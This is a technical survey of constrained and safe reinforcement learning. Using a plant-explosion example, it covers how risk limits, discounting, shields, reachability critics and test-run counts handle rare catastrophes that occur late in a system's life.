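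For a catastrophe, neither remedy can replace the original limit. A single explosion counts as 1, so requiring every run to stay below 0.001 means requiring a probability of zero. If the total leaves out the risks that nobody controls, it is no longer the probability of a catastrophe. A designer can keep the limit on the total and add limits on what the controller may do in later states.

Limits on the spread of costs can even make it optimal to incur extra cost on purpose, as an example in Chow and Pavone (2015), *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, shows. A first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, and a second stage costs 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit on variance is below 25, the best permitted plan is to raise the second-stage cost to 20 whenever the first stage costs 0, so that the total is always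 20 and the variance is zero.

### Renewing the limit at every replanning

A designer who notices that an old limit fits later states badly may be tempted to apply the original limit afresh each time the controller replans. This leads to the opposite error. Suppose the plant's controller replans every 100 minutes for 69 days, which makes 1,000 plans, and each plan may have a risk of at most 0.001. A plan can take all of that risk in its first 100 minutes and schedule safe operation from then on. The controller replans before the safe part begins, and the new plan has another 0.001 to spend. Over the 1,000 plans the probability of an explosion can reach

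1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

although every plan met the limit when the controller made it.

Each new plan should instead get only the permitted risk that earlier plans left unused. If the completed part of the plant's life had a risk of r, the rest may have a risk of at most (d − r)/(1 − r), given that the plant has survived so far. With d = 0.001 and r = 0.0004, that limit is about 0.0006.

### A limit at every reachable state

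Passing on only the remainder of the risk limit keeps the full limit from being renewed, but each plan still has to meet its limit only on average over its possible futures. Ho and colleagues call the result "stochastic self-destruction" and illustrate it with a rover that must cross a cave through one of two tunnels. Rocks in a tunnel cause 10 units of damage, and the limit on expected damage is 5. Tunnel A offers more reward but has a 0.5 probability of being rocky, while tunnel B is free of rocks. The rover's sensor is right 80% of the time, so a reading of "rocky" raises the expected damage in tunnel A to 8 and a reading of "clear" lowers it to 2. Because the average over the two readings is 5, the optimal policy under the usual constraint enters tunnel A even after a reading of "rocky".

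They require the limit to hold after every sequence of observations that the policy can produce. At each such point, the expected cost already incurred plus the discounted cost still to come must be at most d. In a simplified version of the cave problem, this lowers the rover's reward from 12 to 10.

In six test problems, a near-optimal algorithm for the usual constraint broke the stricter limit in 36% to 75% of trials, while the algorithm of Ho and colleagues never did. The loss of reward varied widely. In one problem, where a rover collects rock samples, the reward was 11.77 instead of 11.98, and in a smaller version of the same problem it was 6.52 instead of 10.43. When the usual algorithm replanned at every step with the remaining allowance, violations fell in five of the six problems but disappeared in only one, and in the sixth they rose from 51% to 78%.

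Under the stricter limit, a policy cannot offset higher risk on one branch with lower risk on another. But along any single branch, the allowance is still (d − spent)/γᵗ, which grows as before unless γ = 1.

*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) avoids this growth by treating every continuation as a new run. After every history the policy can produce, the discounted cost from that point on must be at most θ(s), a threshold that depends on the current state s. Earlier cost does not change this threshold, and the threshold is not divided by γᵗ.

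Their constraint rejects one of the policies that a discounted limit usually allows. With γ = 0.99 and θ = 0.001 for every state except the exploded one, Policy B, which is certain to burst the vessel at step 1,000, meets the limit at first. At step 313 the burst is 687 steps away, the discounted cost from there on exceeds 0.001, and the constraint rejects B. Policy C, with its steady hazard, always passes, although it will probably destroy the plant within 100,000 steps. Its discounted future cost is the same at every step until the vessel bursts, so the constraint permits the same risk again each time.

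A constraint on the undiscounted risk over the rest of the plant's life, checked after every history, would reject both. The check at step 0 would limit the lifetime risk, and the later checks would rule out reckless behaviour after a rare fault. The thresholds have to vary with the state, because some faults leave a risk that no action can bring down to 0.001. In those states, θ(s) has to be at least the lowest risk any policy can achieve.

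A policy may need memory to do well under such constraints. In an example from Gan and Mandal, the system starts in s₁ or s₂ with equal probability and moves to s₃, where one action gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, and the other gives neither. The constraints allow no future cost from s₁ but allow a cost of 1 from s₂. A memoryless policy must always choose the action with no cost, so it earns no reward. A policy that remembers its starting state can take the rewarding action after s₂, for an expected reward of γ/2.

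Finding even an approximately best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. For policies with memory, however, Gan and Mandal give an efficient algorithm that comes within any chosen margin of the best reward while exceeding each limit by at most a small amount. While running, the policy needs to store only two numbers, the reward and the cost it still has to produce.

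### A remaining budget carried in the state

Deep reinforcement learning can use the same idea in a simpler form. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add the remaining budget z to the state, so that an ordinary memoryless policy can respond to it. The budget starts at d, and after each step it becomes

new z = (z − cost) / γ.

Once z falls below zero, a large constant penalty replaces the normal reward at every step. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy keeps every run within the budget with probability 1.

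Dividing the remaining budget by γ expresses it in the weights of the next step, but also makes an unspent budget grow by about 1% a step at γ = 0.99. A budget of 0.01 passes 1 at step 459, so the rule forbids every explosion before that step and permits any explosion from then on. Sootla and colleagues set the safety discount factor to 1 in all their experiments, so their budgets could not grow. Anyone who reuses the method should also set it to 1.

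Each method was trained five times, and each resulting policy was tested on 100 runs. On a pendulum swing-up task with a budget of 30, Sauté stayed within the budget with each of the three standard algorithms it was applied to, while Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded it on some runs. With a double pendulum, Lagrangian methods and Constrained Policy Optimization met the budget only on average, staying under it from some starting positions and exceeding it from others. In the more complex Safety Gym tasks, a few Sauté runs exceeded the budget. Sauté also does not prevent violations during training, and very large penalties caused numerical problems.

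Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, instead store the undiscounted cost accumulated so far. Once it exceeds the limit, they reduce the reward by λ/γᵗ times the cost. Dividing by γᵗ cancels the discount on reward, so late harm keeps its full weight. The method is practical only for fairly short runs, because at γ = 0.99 the multiplier 1/γᵗ is too large for a 64-bit floating-point number at step 100,000.

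Budgets of this kind track harm that has already happened, which suits bumps or fuel better than explosions. If each explosion counts as 1, a budget of 1 or more allows the first explosion, while any smaller budget allows none, so Sauté trains the agent toward a zero probability of explosion. A method that permits a risk of one in a thousand has to track a probability in the state instead.

Chow and Pavone carry such a number, which they call the risk-to-go. The cost of the current step plus the average risk-to-go of the next states may not exceed the current risk-to-go. They apply this to "squander or save" with a 0.1 chance of winning, and conclude that the best plan is to save in both cases, for an average satisfaction of 12. They overlooked a better plan that their own rule permits. It gives winners a risk-to-go of 1 and losers 0.2, for an average of

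0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28,

which is within the limit of 0.3. Winners then squander, and the average satisfaction is 14. Carrying the permitted risk keeps later decisions consistent with the original plan, but that plan may still be reckless on an unlikely branch.

### A shield that rations risk

The probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues turns this kind of accounting into a guarantee that holds while the system is still learning. Each state carries a permitted risk q, which starts at the designer's limit. At every step the learner chooses an action, possibly at random, and assigns a permitted risk to each state that could come next. The shield enforces two rules:

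- The permitted risks of the next states, weighted by the probabilities of those states, must average to no more than q.
- No state may receive less than a proven upper bound on β, the lowest undiscounted probability of failure that any policy can achieve from it. A failed state therefore always receives 1.

Suppose the plant's controller has a permitted risk of 0.01. Running hot for a minute causes an explosion with probability 0.001 and a stuck valve with probability 0.01; otherwise the plant keeps running normally. Let β be 0.3 with a stuck valve and 0.002 in normal operation. The explosion must be assigned a permitted risk of 1, which uses 0.001 of the controller's 0.01, and the stuck valve at least 0.3, which uses another 0.003. That leaves 0.006 for normal operation, which has probability 0.989, so its permitted risk is at most 0.006/0.989, or about 0.0061. A second hot minute lowers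 this to 0.0021. A third would need a permitted risk of about 0.006, so the shield blocks it. The controller may still choose at random between hot and cool, as long as it chooses hot no more than about 2% of the time.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that under these rules every memoryless policy in the enlarged state space keeps the probability of ever failing within the limit. The proof is by induction on the number of steps. A working plant cannot fail within zero steps, so that probability is at most q. If the probability of failure within n steps is at most the permitted risk in every state, then the probability within n + 1 steps is at most the average permitted risk of the next states, which the first rule keeps at or below q. The proof does not depend on a discount factor or on how well the policy has been trained.

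The guarantee applies to each run separately, so a thousand training runs with a limit of 0.01 may still cause up to ten explosions on average. If the catastrophe is irreversible, training should therefore take place in a simulator. The restriction reduces the achievable reward only a little. With exact values of β, the best policy under the shield is also the best of all policies that meet the limit. If the shield uses upper bounds on β instead, its best policy approaches that one as the bounds tighten, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below the limit.

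The shield computes β from the safety dynamics, meaning the transition probabilities that affect failure, so these must be known, but the rest of the environment can be left out. In one test task, a Pac-Man game, the shield tracked the positions and directions of the player and the ghost but not the coins. This still required more than 100,000 states.

The other tasks were managing a data buffer for streaming, reaching coloured zones on a grid without hitting bombs, and crossing a field of lava. The last two had two versions each. The limits on the probability of failure ranged from 0.001 to 0.05. With the shield, the algorithm stayed within the limit throughout training on every task, and it reached nearly the highest possible reward in the bomb and lava tasks. It learned slightly more slowly than it did without the shield, but much more slowly in the lava tasks, where the direct route is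 too dangerous. Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrangian method seemed to learn the constraint, but neither optimised the reward on every task.

The comparison gives the shield an advantage, since it received information about the dangers in advance and the competing methods had to discover them. Those methods also had trouble with small limits. When Hamel-De le Court and colleagues raised the limit to 0.5, Constrained Policy Optimization found the best policy in the streaming task and in one bomb task, though more slowly than the shield. The Lagrangian method still failed in both tasks.

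*ProSh* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) presents a later method that doesn't need known dynamics. It estimates the lowest achievable cost with a learned cost critic, so its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy. Its budgets are also discounted, and the average next budget may be as large as the current one divided by γ_c, the discount factor for cost. The budget can therefore grow during operation, which the original shield prevents. Matching γ_c to the plant's lifetime limits this growth to a factor of about 2.7.

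Even the undiscounted shield lets the permitted risk rise on unlikely branches, because its first rule limits only the average. In the plant example, the controller could assign 0.7 to the stuck valve instead of 0.3 and behave recklessly whenever the valve sticks. Large increases must be rare, because a nonnegative quantity whose average never rises has at most a 1/k chance of ever reaching k times its starting value. A permitted risk that starts at 0.001 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 0.1.

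To also rule out recklessness after rare faults, a designer can cap each state's permitted risk at the larger of the original limit and the shield's bound on β for that state. If the bound for a stuck valve were 0.3, the controller would then have to handle the fault as safely as the shield can guarantee. The proof still holds because the cap only removes choices, and it is always possible to assign every state exactly its bound. In "squander or save", a cap of 0.3 would force the winner to save.

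## Training and testing a policy so that late harm counts

A safety limit may count harm at every step in full while the training code still discounts later harm. This happens often because the program checks the limit in one place and computes which actions to discourage in another.

### Why the training signal stays discounted

The usual reason for discounting safety values is that, without a discount, the critic's update may not converge to the right estimates. Li and colleagues discount for this reason, and the discounted update of Yun and colleagues also has only one bounded solution.

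An engineer can avoid the Bellman update by adding up the costs that follow each action in complete runs. These sums are correct on average but noisy. Suppose a robot has a 2.5% chance of a bump at every step, whatever it did before. Over 1,000 steps, the undiscounted total has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of about 4.9, while the discounted sum at γ = 0.99 has a standard deviation of about 1.1. An action that causes one extra bump at once raises both sums by 1, but detecting the rise takes about 20 times as many runs with the undiscounted total as with the discounted sum. Discounting gives less weight to all later bumps, which reduces the noise from those unrelated to the action but also undercounts those the action caused.

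### Safety Gym and its unstated discount

In Safety Gym, a benchmark Ray and colleagues published in 2019, simulated robots reach goals, press buttons and push boxes while avoiding obstacles and marked danger areas. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the episode's cost. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and its expected undiscounted cost may not exceed 25. The two simpler robots trained for 10 million steps and a four-legged one for 100 million, with three runs for each task and algorithm.

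Besides the final reward and final cost per episode, Ray and colleagues report the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over all of training. A rate of 0.025 means the average training episode just met the limit, but over 10 million steps it still amounts to 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the rate can hide large swings between safe and unsafe periods.

The table gives their averages over the 18 constrained tasks, scaled so that proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm without a constraint, scores 1. Trust region policy optimization (TRPO) is another standard algorithm.

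| Algorithm | Reward | Cost above the limit | Cost rate in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

The ranking rule places any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that meets it. Constrained Policy Optimization broke the limit, so its higher reward does not lift it above the agents that met it. With the four-legged robot, PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned almost no reward.

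The paper does not state the discount factor for cost. OpenAI also released the training code as Safety Starter Agents, according to its *Safety Gym* announcement. *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations* (2021) based its comparison algorithms heavily on that code and ran them with γ = 0.99 and episodes of 1,000 steps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, lists a discount factor of 0.99 and a cost limit of 25 for the algorithms it compares. The original experiments probably used 0.99 for cost as well. If so, a contact at the last step counted fully towards the limit but had a weight of only 0.00004 in the training signal for the first action.

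This mismatch probably does little damage in Safety Gym, because a robot that steers into a danger area incurs the cost soon afterwards. For the same reason, a good score in Safety Gym is no evidence that an algorithm can handle late harm.

### How the mismatch misdirects training

Safe Policy Optimization's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a library of safe reinforcement learning algorithms, shows the two calculations side by side. The program first adjusts the Lagrange multiplier λ using the total cost of an episode. It then updates the policy using

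(reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ),

where the cost advantage estimates how much more cost than usual follows an action. The listed discount factor is 0.99.

Suppose a plant's controller can close a relief valve at step 0, which earns one extra unit of reward immediately but causes a spill with a cost of 1 at step 900. The spill adds 1 to the episode's total cost, which correctly raises λ. But the discounted cost of closing the valve is only 0.99⁹⁰⁰, or about 0.00012, so the algorithm starts to discourage it only when λ passes about 8,500. With λ that high, an immediate splash with a cost of 1 would incur a penalty of 8,500 units, and the reward would have a weight of about 1/8,500 in the update. The controller goes to extremes to avoid splashes and nearly stops learning its task, yet it keeps closing the valve. If the threshold leaves some room, the algorithm may instead meet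 it by preventing only splashes, and the spill will still occur.

The library's settings further limit how far back a penalty reaches. Its advantage estimate adds up the critic's errors at later steps, weighting an error k steps later by (0.99 × 0.95)ᵏ. After 100 steps this weight is 0.002, compared with 0.37 from discounting alone. An accurate critic makes up for the difference, because its forecast changes as soon as the valve closes. With an inaccurate critic, the penalty mostly affects the controller's actions in the last few dozen steps before the spill, when it may have been too late to prevent the spill.

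Changes in the multiplier can also disrupt training. *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents act on camera images, found that PPO with a Lagrange multiplier stayed close to the limit but didn't meet it consistently, because the constant adjustment caused fluctuations. A version with a PID controller, which also responds to how fast the cost is changing, met the limits consistently and usually did best, but smoother adjustment doesn't give the critic any more information about a spill 900 steps away.

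Discounting the episode total as well would remove the mismatch, but λ would then barely respond to the late spill, so the critic has to change instead.

### Raising the discount factor

The simplest change is to raise the discount factor for cost. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) used values of 0.99 and 0.995 in Safety Gym. At 0.995, a cost 1,000 steps ahead keeps 0.7% of its weight, compared with 0.004% at 0.99.

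Some papers use much lower discount factors. *Action Mapping for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Environments with Constraints* (2024) describes its safety critic as estimating the expected cumulative cost or the probability of failure. One of its algorithms combines a discount factor of 0.9 with a threshold of 0.05. With these settings, an unavoidable failure 29 steps ahead has a value of 0.047, which is below the threshold, so it passes.

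An engineer can also start with a low discount factor and raise it in stages. At 0.9 the critic quickly learns about harm a few steps away, and each later stage starts from estimates that are already roughly right. The threshold and multiplier have to change at each stage, because a steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 0.25 at γ = 0.9, 2.5 at 0.99 and 25 at 0.999. Raising the factor gradually makes training easier, but a critic that finishes at 0.99 can detect harm no further ahead than one trained at 0.99 from the start.

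### Learning the smallest safety margin

A different kind of critic predicts how close the system will ever come to danger. Let g(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the thickness of a vessel wall above the required minimum, so that a negative value means a violation. For a fixed policy without randomness, the smallest margin from s onwards satisfies

V(s) = min{g(s), V(next state)}.

This equation has the fault described earlier for undiscounted cost. For a plant that idles forever with a margin of 4 mm, every number up to 4 satisfies it.

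Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made the update a contraction by adding a discount factor:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{g(s), V(next state)}.

For the idling plant, only V = 4 now satisfies the equation. When the critic is used to find the safest policy, V(next state) becomes the largest value any action can achieve.

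Suppose the wall is now 4 mm above the minimum, and the critic predicts that it will eventually be 1 mm below. With γ = 0.99, one update gives

0.01 × 4 + 0.99 × min{4, −1} = 0.04 − 0.99 = −0.95.

The undiscounted value is −1, so the error is small and the sign is right. But the error grows with every step back from the violation. If the margin stays at 4 mm until a sudden violation of 1 mm, the value k steps beforehand is 4 − 5γᵏ. At γ = 0.99 this is positive 23 or more steps beforehand, so even a perfectly trained critic would classify the plant as safe when a violation is inevitable. At γ = 0.999 the value becomes positive at 224 steps, and at γ = 0.9999 at 2,232.

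If a catastrophe incurs a one-time cost of 1, a discounted value of exactly zero rules out catastrophe at any distance, but a positive discounted margin does not, because large margins now can outweigh a violation later. Capping the margin reduces this problem. With a cap of 0.01 mm and γ = 0.99, the value changes sign when the violation is 460 steps away instead of 23, though the critic then gives less information about how safe a safe state is.

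In October 2026, Rao and colleagues combined this critic with ordinary learning from reward. Their update uses the smaller of the task value and the current policy's safety value, so extra reward cannot compensate for poor safety. They tested it on 11 simulated robot tasks, training five policies per task and running each 300 times. The highest average cost on any task was 0.03, while the comparison methods sometimes had far higher costs. An average of 0.03 per run is very good for bumps or brief speeding, but for catastrophes it would be 30 times a limit of 0.001. The method still uses a discount factor below 1, and its proofs apply to tables of values, not to the neural networks in the tests. It also needs a continuous safety margin that falls as danger approaches. A designer has such a margin for a thinning wall, but perhaps not for a hidden crack.

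### Looking many steps ahead at once

The discounted margin update passes information back only one step at a time. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead updates the critic using a look-ahead of n steps, where n is random and the look-ahead continues after each step with probability p. The new estimate is the smallest margin over those n steps. With probability qⁿ, the estimate also includes the critic's forecast at the end of them.

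The critic's old errors can enter only through that forecast, so the update shrinks them by at least the average of qⁿ:

q(1 − p) / (1 − pq).

With p = q = 0.99, as in the main experiments, this is about 0.50. One update therefore halves the largest error, whereas an update with the discounted equation at γ = 0.99 is guaranteed to remove only 1% of it.

These settings still give very little weight to violations in the distant future. Under the update, a violation k steps ahead has a weight of 0.99ᵏ(1 + k/100). This is 0.73 at 100 steps, about twice the usual weight, but only 0.0005 at 1,000 steps. Raising p to 0.9999 increases the weight at 1,000 steps to 0.91, and the update still contracts. But look-aheads then average 10,000 steps, so the engineer needs very long recordings.

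Chen and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid robot, both in simulation and in reality, by pushing it or throwing balls at it. They measured how early the critic warned of a violation, as a share of the time from the start of the run to the violation, and how many doomed states it classified as safe.

| Task | Warning time, new method | Warning time, discounted | Doomed states missed, new method | Doomed states missed, discounted |
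|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, flat ground | 99.98% | 22.05% | 0.21% | 49.31% |
| Simulated, rough ground | 97.92% | 21.94% | 6.49% | 59.68% |
| Simulated, thrown balls | 99.40% | 22.61% | 6.12% | 60.47% |
| Real, flat ground | 80.91% | 62.07% | 20.31% | 45.21% |
| Real, thrown balls | 73.59% | 13.52% | 30.54% | 72.20% |

With p = 0 the look-ahead is always one step, and the simulated results were almost as poor as those of the discounted method. This supports Chen and colleagues' explanation that slow, step-by-step learning caused the poor results. On the real robot on flat ground, a much shorter look-ahead, with p = 0.5, gave the longest warning. They suggest that noisy sensors make distant events harder to predict.

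The falls probably came soon after the disturbance. Cutting the longest look-ahead from 200 steps to 50 hardly changed the results, so the experiment provides little evidence about harm thousands of steps away. The method also evaluates an already trained policy. Chen and colleagues explain how it could guide training but did not test that.

### Working backwards from a fixed end

Discounting becomes unnecessary if the critic works backwards from a known last step. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) sets the value at the last step equal to the margin there. The critic then computes each earlier value using only numbers it already has. Because the time step is an input, no state's value can depend on itself, so a false forecast cannot sustain itself as it does for an idling plant.

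One method divides the period into windows and trains a separate network for each, starting with the last. It then freezes each trained network and uses its values as a fixed end point for the window before it. Because errors can still pass from later windows to earlier ones, the method corrects each network against simulated runs before freezing it, giving extra weight to states that the critic wrongly rated as safe.

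In one test, two cars approach each other on a road narrowed by a stranded vehicle, and one of them has to give way early in an eight-second manoeuvre. The new method succeeded in 99.71% of runs, compared with 3.52% for a reinforcement learning method and 2.50% for another neural method. In a quadrotor test, the success rate was only 4.82%, because failure was already unavoidable from most of the random starting states. But the critic wrongly classified a state as safe in only 0.14% of cases, compared with 67.67% for the reinforcement learning method.

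The success rate on the narrow road corresponds to 286 failures in 100,000 runs, a risk of 0.0029. This is much lower than the other methods' risk, but almost three times a limit of 0.001. The method also needs a simulator that can start from any state, and it assumes that the control inputs affect the motion linearly. For a plant that runs for 100,000 steps, the engineer would have to train many windows and keep the accumulated error small across them.

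### Charging every first violation equally

*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) uses "eventual discounting", which gives every run with a violation the same cost no matter when the violation happens. It applies the discount only when a violation occurs and uses a factor of 1 for every other step. A one-time catastrophe therefore keeps its full weight however late it happens.

They train a backup policy on this cost to be as safe as possible, and another policy to do the task. A shield allows a task action only if the risk of taking it and then following the backup policy is below ε_t, the allowance for step t. One version estimates this risk with a separate critic that looks only H* steps ahead. The critic has one table of values for each number of remaining steps, so, like the windows of Feng and colleagues, it needs no discount.

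This version assumes, much as Yang and colleagues do, that any action too risky in the long run is also too risky within H* steps. If H* is 100, this assumption fails for a vessel that bursts 1,000 steps after the damage, so an engineer has to base H* on the slowest kind of failure.

The risks allowed at each step must sum to at most ε, the risk permitted for the whole run. If ε = 0.001 and the run has 100,000 steps, an equal split allows a risk of 10⁻⁸ per step, far smaller than most critics can estimate accurately.

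Their theorem is that the total risk then stays within ε if the backup's own risk from the start is below ε. This is not quite right, because the backup's risk and the risk the shield allows from task actions can add up. Suppose ε = 0.01 and a run has two steps with an allowance of 0.005 each. At the first step every action fails with probability 0.009, so the shield uses the backup. At the second step the backup never fails, but the task action fails with probability 0.0049, and the shield allows it. The total risk is 0.009 + 0.991 × 0.0049, or about 0.0139. The designer can correct this by requiring the backup's initial risk plus all the allowances to be at most ε.

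In tests with known transition probabilities, the method earned more reward than the probabilistic shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues on all four tasks. Its measured safety was 0.951 on the streaming task, slightly below the required 0.96, and at least 0.995 on the other three. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute the higher reward to their learner having simpler choices, since it does not have to assign a permitted risk to every possible next state.

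### Turning a total into an equivalent discounted cost

Some undiscounted problems can be converted into exactly equivalent discounted ones, which a standard algorithm can solve while still giving late harm its full weight. Eugene Feinberg and Jefferson Huang give the conditions in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*. For total-cost problems, the main condition in its simplest form is that the expected number of steps until the process ends never exceeds some fixed number K, whatever the starting state and policy.

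Let M(s) be at least 1 and at most K, and suppose that under every action

M(s) ≥ 1 + E[M(next state)],

with M = 0 once the process has ended. M(s) is then an upper limit on the expected remaining life. The new problem has the discount factor β = 1 − 1/K. It divides the cost in state s by M(s), and multiplies the probability of moving from s to s′ by M(s′)/(βM(s)). The condition on M ensures that these new probabilities add up to at most 1, and any remainder becomes the chance of ending at no cost. Multiplying the new discounted cost by M(s) gives the original total exactly.

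The earlier plant explodes with probability 0.01 per step and retires safely with probability 0.03, so it lasts 25 steps on average. This gives M = K = 25 and β = 0.96. The expected cost per step becomes 0.01/25 = 0.0004, and the probability of continuing becomes 0.96 × 25/(0.96 × 25) = 1. The new discounted cost is 0.0004/(1 − 0.96) = 0.01. Multiplying it by 25 gives 0.25, the plant's true lifetime risk.

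A plant that can idle forever does not meet the condition, because its expected life has no upper limit. A fixed retirement date solves this if the state includes the step number. With a lifetime of 100,000 steps, β is 0.99999. The conversion is exact, unlike ordinary discounting at that rate, but learning is just as slow. Multiplying by M(s) can also magnify the critic's errors by a factor of up to 100,000.

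For average cost, Feinberg and Huang require a state that the system reaches within a bounded expected time from every starting state, under every policy. This requirement can hold for a plant that restarts after each repair, but not for one where an explosion is avoidable and permanent.

### Harm that a learner cannot discover by trial

None of these methods helps if the training data contain no sign of the catastrophe. When every recorded cost is 0, a critic that always predicts 0 fits the data perfectly, whatever its discount factor. Ray and colleagues note that standard algorithms without stored experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them". An explosion that destroys a real plant can't be repeated for training, so the information has to come from a model, an adviser or a warning signal.

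If the model is a small, known table of transition probabilities, sound value iteration can calculate the risk directly. If the model is a simulator, the engineer should start some runs from late states, such as a vessel that is already 900 steps old. The critic then gets data on bursts after 100 steps, and can use it to update its estimates for younger vessels if other runs cover the steps in between.

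In *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (delegative reinforcement learning), Vanessa Kosoy studies a learner that can hand over any decision to an adviser. The learner faces a hidden threat that may strike at any time until someone removes it. The adviser must act sensibly once the threat is gone, but before then it may lose some long-term value at each step. Kosoy proves that the learner can remove the threat with probability close to 1, even in cases where the adviser alone would almost certainly fail. The proof requires that the threat be slow to strike compared with the time the learner needs, and that the learner's set of possible environments include the true one.

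In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (2016), Zachary Lipton and colleagues observed that a neural network can forget a catastrophe it has learned to avoid, because examples of it disappear from recent experience, and then cause it again. They train a second network to recognise states within a chosen number of steps before a catastrophe, and penalise the first network in proportion to the second network's output.

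The second network also needs examples of catastrophes, so the original method suits simulators. For a real plant, an engineer would have to train it on earlier warning signs, such as a thin wall or a pressure alarm. The warning period has to begin while the harm is still preventable. If an overheated wall is beyond saving 50 steps before it bursts, a network that recognises only the last 20 steps will warn too late.

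### Testing whether late harm counts

A useful first test is to plot the probability that the catastrophe has happened by step H against H, with H on a logarithmic scale. The table gives points on this curve for the three example policies. Policy A has a risky start, B is certain to fail at step 1,000, and C has a constant hazard of 0.00001.

| Steps completed | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.001 |
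| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.095 |
| 100,000 | 0.002 | 1 | 0.632 |

The engineer should mark four values on the plot: the permitted risk, the planned lifetime, the length of a training episode, and 1/(1 − γ), the number of steps over which cost carries much weight in the critic's estimate. If the curve crosses the permitted risk later than both the episode length and 1/(1 − γ), but before the planned lifetime ends, training may not have accounted for the danger.

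The second test adds a deliberate catastrophe to the simulator. The engineer makes one attractive early action always cause a cost of 1 after a chosen delay, then retrains the policy. The state must record that the action was taken, or the critic cannot connect it with the later cost. The table shows what to expect from a typical faulty set-up with 1,000-step episodes, a limit on the undiscounted total cost and a critic with γ = 0.99.

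| Delay in steps | Cost measured in the episode | Correct output of the critic after the action | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.90 | The policy soon avoids the action |
| 900 | 1 | 0.00012 | λ keeps rising and reward falls, but the action remains |
| 1,500 | 0 | 0.0000003 | Nothing changes |

If λ rises in the test but the policy keeps choosing the action, the critic needs to look further ahead. If λ does not rise, the measured total leaves out the harm, and the engineer has to lengthen the episode or add a penalty for the risk that remains at its end. The test should include delays as long as the planned lifetime, since a setup that passes with a delay of 900 steps may fail with one of 9,000.

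### How many runs a test needs

Short tests reveal very little about rare failures. Ten runs of 1,000 steps give policy C 10,000 chances to fail, and the probability of seeing any failure is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095.

A policy that will probably destroy the plant within 100,000 steps would pass this test with a perfect record more than nine times out of ten. Testers would need about 300 such runs for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. No number of these runs would reveal policy B's failure, because each one ends just before the burst, as ACPO's evaluation runs would have. A run one step longer would reveal it. Testers can find a constant hazard by adding runs, but to find damage that builds up, they need longer runs or runs that start from a worn state.

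If all n runs are free of failures, there is a simple upper limit on the risk. A policy that fails with probability p per run has a clean record with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If n test runs all finish without a failure, the risk of failure per run is, with 95% confidence, at most about 3/n. For ten such runs, the exact formula gives a limit of about 26%. Feng and colleagues also tested their method on simulated racing cars and had no collisions in 50 trials of 40 seconds, so the risk per trial is at most about 6% at the same confidence level. The same controller without their safety filter crashed in about half of its trials. The filter clearly works, but 50 trials are too few to show that the risk is as low as one in a thousand.

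To show that a plant's lifetime risk of failure is below 0.001, an engineer needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, each covering the full lifetime. At 100,000 steps per run, this is 300 million steps, or about 570 years of operation at one step a minute. Only a simulator can run that many steps, and the result then applies to the simulator rather than the plant. A single failure in n runs raises the upper limit on the risk to about 4.7/n, so the engineer would need about 4,700 runs with at most one failure.

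Testing rare situations separately can save many runs. Suppose a valve sticks in 1% of lifetimes, and the controller causes an explosion in 5% of those. The overall risk is 0.0005, so ordinary tests need about 6,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one explosion. If every run starts with a stuck valve, 59 runs are enough. To estimate the overall risk, the engineer then multiplies the risk measured in these runs by the frequency of the fault, which has to come from reliable data.

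The 3/n rule assumes that the runs are independent and that the engineer chose the policy before seeing the results. Suppose an engineer tests 100 candidate policies for 1,000 runs each, and every policy has a risk of 0.003 per run. About five will have a clean record by luck. Reporting a risk below 0.003 for one of those five would understate its risk, so the chosen policy needs to be tested on new runs. Further training changes the policy, so the count of clean runs must then restart from zero.
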